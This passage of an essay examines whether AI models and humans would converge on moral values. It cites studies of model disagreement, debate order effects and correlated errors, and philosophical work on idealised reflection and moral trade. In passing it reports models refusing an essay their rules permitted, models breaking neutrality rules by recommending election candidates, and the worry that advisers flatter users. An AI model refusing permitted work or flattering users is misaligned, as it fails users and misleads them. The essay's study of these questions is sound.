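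Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score the real replies. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using the larger of the two values' results, and counted 1.5 or above as high. Six replies at 1 and six at 4 have a standard deviation of 1.5, while eleven at 3 and one at 6 have a standard deviation of about 0.8.

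Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models. The first threshold is easy to meet, since twelve models form 66 pairs and only one pair had to disagree. Neither figure estimates how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to divide them. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models, also influenced what counted as favouring a value, which affected every model's score.

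Still, the models probably don't share one complete set of values, since they disagreed on 70,000 scenarios. Both values in a pair were usually ones any developer would endorse, such as diplomatic cooperation or national sovereignty. The models seem to recognise much the same considerations but weigh them differently, as people do.

Tests that ask models to judge somebody else's behaviour give a different impression. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgements with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. Models matched people well when people agreed with one another, but when people were evenly split, even the best models often kept giving the same verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared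 with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the values models mentioned and 5.5% of those people mentioned.

One likely reason for the contrast is that Russo's models had to judge an act, while Zhang's had to decide whether to help with one. Two models may agree that glamorising shoplifting is irresponsible and still disagree about whether to write a story that does so, because that decision depends heavily on how far their developers want them to go along with users.

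### Makers and languages

If developers influence a model's values, models from one company should resemble each other more than they resemble a rival's. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern for many values. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini on emotional depth and OpenAI's models on efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, there was no clear difference between companies.

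Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a questionnaire. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 acts were, such as copying a classmate's exam answers or joking with competitors about one's own company. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings, and OpenAI's rated disloyalty especially leniently. On average, the models rated cruelty and unfairness as worse than a representative sample of Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience as less bad. For nearly every company, larger and more capable models were further from the American average than smaller ones, and in the same direction.

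*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also places most leading models near one extreme of the human range. By its measure, closed models, which only their developers can modify, exceeded the human baseline by 87%, and open models exceeded it by 43%.

A moral realist might hope that more capable models are moving away from the average person's moral views because they understand morality better. The cause could also be training, since the companies with the most capable models put great effort into training them to behave well and may all have similar ideas about what that means. Kirgis calls his results preliminary and says he cannot tell which stage of training produced the differences.

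Models' political views also seem to reflect their makers. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and looked for moral judgments in the descriptions. Models from different parts of the world judged the figures differently. American models differed among themselves over progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed from those aimed at domestic ones. This qualifies Mazeika's finding that models cluster politically, because models that appear similar on American policy may still disagree about a Chinese or Russian leader.

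The same model can give different moral verdicts in different languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages. They scored how closely the models' judgments of dilemmas matched those of native speakers of each language, with 1 as a perfect match. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The reasons varied less than the verdicts. In the one model studied more closely, reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common.

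Some of the gap could be a lack of skill, since these models may understand Hindi less well than English. They seem to have used one general style of moral reasoning in most of the languages, but their verdicts still differed. They did not just adopt the outlook of each language's speakers.

### Who speaks first

Debate might show whether models have good reasons to give each other. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) set up debates between GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose the 1,000 posts that had most divided human commenters on a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In the first format, two models gave verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and judged again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to look for the correct verdict and not to change their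 minds merely to agree.

Claude and GPT gave the same verdict before discussion in 66% of cases, agreed after discussion in another 25% and never agreed in 9%. When paired with Gemini, GPT changed its first verdict in only 6 of the 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini changed its own in 412.

GPT behaved quite differently when the models took turns, which suggests that it wasn't just stubborn or making better arguments. The two models agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but 40% of the time if GPT did. The dilemmas were the same, so most of the extra agreement came from GPT following Claude. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that having just seen another model's verdict raised GPT's odds of giving the same one about ninefold, which would raise a 50% chance to about 90%. The odds rose about fivefold for Gemini and hardly changed for Claude.

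Speaking order could also affect which verdict the models reached. When all three models debated and GPT went first and Claude last, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with the person judged not at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

Some signs point to real persuasion. The values the models cited became 30–60% more similar in debates that ended in agreement, but only 6–17% more similar in debates that did not. However, a model that switches its verdict has to write a new justification, and the easiest way is to reuse its opponent's last message, so the added similarity may come from copying. The AI data analysts that read one another's reports also seem to have agreed largely by copying.

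Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently. Until someone tests them, a unanimous verdict from a panel of AI advisers should carry less weight if the advisers answered in turn. A cautious user would collect each adviser's first answer separately.

### Twelve advisers who count as two

Even separate answers may share mistakes. Suppose n advisers each estimate how many jobs the wage law will eliminate. Their errors all have the same variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then

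v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If the errors were independent, the average of k advisers would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With twelve advisers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 12/6.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation of errors | 3 advisers count as | 12 count as | 100 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
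| 0 | 3 | 12 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between advisers' errors is r, a group of any size never counts as more than 1/r independent advisers. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand advisers count as fewer than two independent ones. The formula is exact only for averages of numerical estimates with equally correlated errors, so it is a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts.

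In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often 71 models shared mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs.

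These percentages can't go into the formula, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer, not how their errors correlate. A third test comes closer to measuring that correlation. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, and Kim and colleagues compared a sample of the ratings with ratings of their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. By the formula, twelve such models would count as about 1.5 independent ones.

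That is probably too pessimistic, because it treats the human ratings as the truth. If a person rates a good CV too low, every model that rates it properly seems to make the same error. Wrong official answers could similarly inflate the multiple-choice figures by making the best models appear to share mistakes. So could tempting wrong answers, which even two people can choose independently. These problems might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

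The larger difficulty for ethics is that nobody has a list of correct answers to check the models against. The formula does not count two models' agreement against them when both are right, so a researcher has to know the right answers to find r. A moral realist can say that the models' moral errors are probably correlated too, since they learned about ethics the same way they learned everything else, but she can't measure how strongly. An antirealist would say that there are no errors to correlate, at least where the models have the facts right.

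### Rules, refusals and silence

Companies also write rules for their models and use them in training. Under OpenAI's published rules, for example, its models should take an objective point of view and not have an agenda. A model that follows such rules will usually decline to say which party it favours. If two models both decline, their answers match, but this doesn't show whether they agree about politics.

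A forced choice gets an answer from a model that would otherwise give no opinion, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" may reveal a preference that it might never otherwise express or act on. Models also sometimes break their developers' neutrality rules. In one of Zhang's scenarios, an undecided voter demanded one-sided advice about a presidential election. GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden, and xAI's Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. Both are Democrats, but two lapses are far too few to show how either model would answer if its developer had never asked for neutrality.

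AI models can disagree even when they share the same rules. Zhang and colleagues found more than 26,000 distinct scenarios that sharply divided five OpenAI models. When three models from different companies judged whether replies complied with OpenAI's rules, any two of them agreed only 68–77% of the time. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. OpenAI's o3 judged the reply acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out such important theories.

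Models may also agree on something their rules don't require. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, though the rules require them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of the rules. The models may have refused because they knew the evidence on vaccines or because safety training had made them cautious, and the refusals alone cannot show which.

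Removing the developer's instructions is one way to look for values that don't depend on them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), each model did nine runs in which it repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. Three values, including honesty, appeared in most of every model's runs. GPT-4o seldom used the word "honest", but it repeatedly wrote instructions to be accurate and transparent. This is suggestive, since nobody required the models to write honesty into their instructions. However, developers had already trained all of them to be honest, and changing a model's instructions doesn't undo its training.

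### Models brought up apart

Agreement among today's models on ethics can't pass Williams's test, because shared text and similar training would explain most of it whether or not the agreed view was true. Their disagreement doesn't refute moral realism either, since some of it comes from company rules, the language used or the order in which the models speak.

A better experiment would use capable models trained on separate collections of text, under different rules. Researchers might train one group only on Chinese sources and another only on Arabic ones, after removing translations, quotations from the other collection and anything written by an AI. Within each group, some models would get one company's rules, some another's and some none. Researchers would train larger and smaller versions of each and ask all of them the same moral questions, in several formats. They would also ask about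 arithmetic and physics, to check that separately trained models could converge at all.

If models agree because they were trained on the same text, they should agree mainly within groups that share that text, and greater ability should do little to bring the groups together. If they agree because they were given the same rules, models with those rules should agree across groups, and models with no rules should not. If reasoning leads to shared values, the groups should start apart and move closer as the models become more able, even on questions where their training texts gave opposite answers.

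In a smaller version, researchers could train a model on writing from before 1800, with every attack on slavery removed, and see whether it came to condemn slavery by itself. If larger models did so more often than smaller ones, that would be much better evidence for moral insight than any number of present-day models condemning slavery.

Both experiments would be difficult. Capable models need a lot of text, so a model trained on one small collection might not be capable enough for its views to matter. Cleaning the text would also be hard, because a sermon about mercy can still contain an argument against slavery. Every group would still learn from humans, who share instincts and needs as well as arguments, so the groups could agree because of something they had all inherited from humanity. Ruling that out would require a capable mind that had learned about the world without reading what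 people wrote about it.

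## Whether longer reflection would bring values together

An experiment with separately trained models could show whether greater ability brings values together now, but people and AIs may go on thinking about ethics for thousands of years. Philosophers often explore where this would lead by asking about idealised reflection, the reasoning an agent would do with full information, no errors and ample time. Nobody has done this, so the evidence is indirect.

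Some philosophers also use idealised reflection to explain what makes something valuable. Many antirealists deny that there are independent moral facts but still want to say that people can be mistaken about what to value. Ideal-adviser theories allow for such mistakes by defining what is good for a person as what a better-informed and clearer-thinking version of her would want for her. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, notes that subjectivist theories of the good rely heavily on this kind of idealisation. On such a theory, adviser C might be wrong to count lost jobs double, because she might stop doing so if she knew what losing a job was like. Adviser A might be wrong too, and the theory doesn't guarantee that their ideal selves would choose the same weight.

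People who disagree about moral realism can still agree about where reflection would lead. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online post, describes a hypothetical antirealist and realist who both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection. They disagree only about whether those ideals are really true.

### Extrapolating what people want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Its designers would not have to know the right values in advance. But the proposal depends on some convergence, because the AI could do little if the wishes had little in common. If people's ideal selves nearly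 all opposed torture but disagreed about how many people should exist, the AI could prevent torture but would have no instructions about population.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a problem for all such proposals in his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, which Forethought cites in support of its argument. A person can be idealised in many ways, which may produce selves with different values, and he sees no neutral way to choose among them. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Should an altruist's idealised reflection include reading it? Beforehand she would call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had enlightened her. Realists can ask which of her two selves is right about egoism, but ideal-adviser theorists can't, because in their view her ideal self settles what is right for her.

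Even someone who read every book might end up with different values depending on which she read first. She could choose the method of reflection she prefers, but she may be torn between several, or prefer one that leaves her mistakes uncorrected. To let her ideal self choose, she would already need to know which self is ideal. If the self that a method produces approves of the method, that is also weak evidence that the method is good. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

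This is a strong objection to the idea that each person already has exactly one set of ideal values. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, which requires only some overlap. Carlsmith himself thinks none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to devote their resources to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake, whichever method is best.

### How much agreement a great future needs

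In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a much stronger condition than overlap. They ask whether most people with power would converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, which they call widespread, accurate and motivating convergence. If such convergence were likely enough, even a global dictatorship might turn out well, because the dictator would work out what was good and come to want it. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

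Their standard is high because they argue elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value humanity could achieve. They think people might still reach one of these futures if enough of them knew what to aim at and wanted to reach it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect present agreement about goods like health to break down as people gain more power to get exactly what they want. Suppose one philanthropist cares only about pleasure and another only about satisfying preferences, and both think the first $10 billion should go to curing diseases. With any further money, the first would build machines that produce bliss, and the second would help people carry out their plans. They would therefore agree on how to spend all of a $10 billion budget but only 1% of a $1 trillion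 budget, even though their values are the same in both cases.

They also think people agree partly because they have done so little moral reflection. In the same way, two people who walk from the same spot in directions one degree apart will be only about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. In a mathematical version, views drift at random from one starting point, and the expected distance between any two of them grows with the square root of time, so it would be ten times as large after 100 years as after one. Advanced technology could add to the drift by letting people alter their own minds or choose AI advisers with different training and personalities.

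The comparison explains their view well but doesn't support it, because it assumes that nothing guides the walkers. If good arguments closed a tenth of the remaining gap between people every year, less than 1% of it would be left after 44 years. If there were several points of attraction, like the resting points in Häggström's picture, people who started close together might stay together but end up far from people who started elsewhere.

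### If there is a moral truth

Longer reflection might bring people's values together by leading them to a moral truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that moral realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but they doubt that people would act on those beliefs. If the truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, it may be very different from what people want, and they think most people would probably find it weird or even alien. For example, it might turn out that people ought to give up most of their resources to create beings capable of much better experiences than their own. People might avoid learning this, or might learn it and carry on as before.

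A realist can answer that people could accept such a conclusion gradually. Many slaveholders in the eighteenth century would have found today's views on race alien, but many of their descendants hold those views and act on them. Whatever caused that change, a view that is very far from what people want can motivate people a few generations later. But the descendants gave up much less by accepting racial equality than the slaveholders would have, and a truth that required great sacrifices from everyone might never become easy to accept.

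### If there is not

On the simplest kind of antirealism, one outcome is morally better than another for a person if she prefers it. Accurate convergence is then very unlikely, because everyone else would have to come to share her present preferences, including her special concern that she herself should not starve.

Antirealists have more reason to expect convergence if they accept an ideal-adviser theory, since people with different preferences now might still have similar ideal selves. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an antirealist who doubts that there are objective moral facts should also doubt that there is an objectively correct way to idealise people. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, the results depend on many choices that neither facts nor logic can settle, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters.

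Shared values can still leave some choices open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, wanting the future to contain as much happiness as possible, but they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Parfit observed that quenching a strong thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality, so "the most pleasure" may not be a single goal. Perhaps everyone could aim at whatever experiences attract minds most strongly, but Forethought replies that people already value some experiences that don't attract them in this way, such as those that take them outside their comfort zone.

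The process of reflection has free parameters too. A person has to decide how much to trust her first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, how far she is willing to move from her present views, and even how much consistency matters.

Complete agreement is difficult because there are many questions to agree on. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 10 independent questions, they have about a 35% chance of agreeing on all of them. With 50 questions, the chance falls to about 0.5%. In practice the chances would be higher, because people who agree on one question are more likely to agree on the next.

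How much the remaining disagreements matter depends on how value adds up. Suppose two people agree on 45 of the 50 questions. If each question contributes equally to how good the future is, each person would think the other's ideal future was 90% as good as her own. If one wrong answer can ruin a future, each might think the other's was almost worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse's pessimism therefore relies heavily on their claim that the target is narrow. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse warned against treating a future that achieves only a tiny fraction of the possible value as barren, since it could still be wildly better than the world today.

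The same claim leads them to doubt a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. They think shared human preferences are much too vague to lead everyone to one narrow target. Something about the world would have to lead people there, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and it should lead aliens and AIs there too. That seems right for arguments. It is less clear for another possibility they mention, that having a good experience makes one believe it is good, since an AI that could not have the experience would not learn from it. Common human feelings might be enough for looser agreement, such as a shared opposition to torture, so the middle position remains plausible there.

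### Better philosophers

Optimists can reply that humans are a poor guide to what reflection can achieve. Nick Bostrom speculates in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted by Forethought, that philosophy makes slow progress because the human brain is unsuited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do it. The finding that the order of two examples can change philosophers' principles fits Bostrom's view well.

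Better thinkers could also correct the false beliefs behind many moral disagreements, along with logical errors that people recognise once someone points them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to do much of this. They imagine each person running billions of simulations of herself, with each simulation reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. But they doubt that correcting these errors would bring everyone to agree, because people who made neither kind of error could still start from different values or reflect in different ways.

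If nearly all of a person's billion simulated selves reached the same values, and other people's simulations reached those values too, the random walk would be a poor model of reflection. If her simulated selves disagreed with one another, there would be little reason to expect her to agree with a stranger.

In a forum discussion of the subject, one hopeful participant suggested that very rational people would notice that their equally rational peers had different moral intuitions, and would treat their own as weak evidence. They might then all defer to a survey of everyone's views, and so act alike even if their intuitions still differed. But deferring makes sense only if the intuitions are evidence of something beyond what people want. An antirealist who learns that 70% of people want a larger population may see no reason to want it too.

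An antirealist in the same discussion expected people to agree that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so requires little sacrifice, but to keep disagreeing about population, religion and whether nature matters for its own sake. This roughly fits the studies of human moral disagreement, which found more agreement about which things matter than about how much they matter.

Some readers of the Forethought essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want. If most people came to want this, they could keep their different tastes and still share an important final value. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a person's reflective self may differ so much from her present self that she can't be confident in such a prediction. They compare her to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison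 is fair, but it also applies to pessimists who are sure their later selves would stop caring about others.

### Advice that nobody takes

Even if every AI adviser reached the same moral view, the people they advised might not adopt it. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is wrong. People might use AI advisers this way too. An environmentalist could tell hers to reflect for a million years on how to protect nature, while forbidding it to question whether nature matters most.

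Other people might not want to follow the results of reflection. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that, after a million years of thought, he would no longer be able to justify putting her interests above a stranger's. He would probably buy the present anyway. An adviser could try to explain the argument to him, but it might not persuade him without those years of thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

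People also disagree about how much they want values to change. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who think a great future would have to be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. The first group might see a surprising conclusion as a sign that reflection had gone wrong, while the second might see it as progress.

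The advisers' own agreement might also be weaker evidence of convergence than it looked. Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AIs could not reason about ethics as genuinely as humans do. But he notes that developers can train a skill much more easily when they have plenty of uncontroversial right answers, which they lack in ethics. An AI might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear, in which case advisers would agree with each other only when their users did.

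Greater wealth might make people more willing to follow moral advice, because someone who already has everything she wants for herself gives up little by helping others. Billionaires provide a rough test. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. However, they probably reinvest most of their income, and donations may be 20–50% of what they spend. These figures give little support to the hope that great wealth makes people generous, though they don't show that it makes people selfish.

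### Trading instead of agreeing

People who never come to agree can still strike bargains, which the philosopher Toby Ord called moral trade in a 2015 article. Will MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could control the Earth while the utilitarians settled distant galaxies.

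To illustrate how much each side might gain, suppose the environmentalists give 90 of 100 points to controlling the Earth and 10 to controlling everything else, while the utilitarians give 1 point to the Earth and 99 to everything else. Each side's score rises in proportion to how much of each it controls.

| Arrangement | Environmentalists' score | Utilitarians' score |
|---|---|---|
| Each side controls half of the Earth and half of everything else | 50 | 50 |
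| Environmentalists control the Earth, utilitarians everything else | 90 | 99 |

Both sides do far better by trading, though neither has changed its values. A small minority can gain too. If the utilitarians started with only 1% of everything, they could exchange their 1% of the Earth for another 5% of everything else. Their score would rise from 1 to about 6, and the environmentalists' from 99 to 99.4. But 6 is still far below 99, so trade substitutes for agreement much better when each side starts with a substantial share.

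MacAskill thinks partial convergence followed by trade is the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. AI could help by finding bargains and making contracts that neither side could break. Even so, his best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve about 5–10% of its potential value. This estimate is a personal judgement and excludes the risk of futures with enormous suffering.

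Trade works badly when both sides want the same resources for different purposes. If one group wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with bliss and another wants to fill them with wisdom, each can gain galaxies only at the other's expense. They might solve this by creating beings who are both very blissful and very wise. But two religious groups that worship different gods may find no such compromise, even though their values seem more alike. Trade also requires that many groups have some power, and that the majority does not ban what a minority values most.

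Threats are a more serious danger because they exploit the same differences in values that make trade possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a large number of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and use the other 99% well. If harms and benefits count equally, the total is 99 − 1 = 98, compared with 100 without threats. If harms count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing.

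Laws against threats might help, and most countries already ban extortion and blackmail. But Forethought notes that no legal system yet bans every threat that destroys value. General intelligences with different values would also have to agree on such a law, and those that expected to gain from making threats might refuse.
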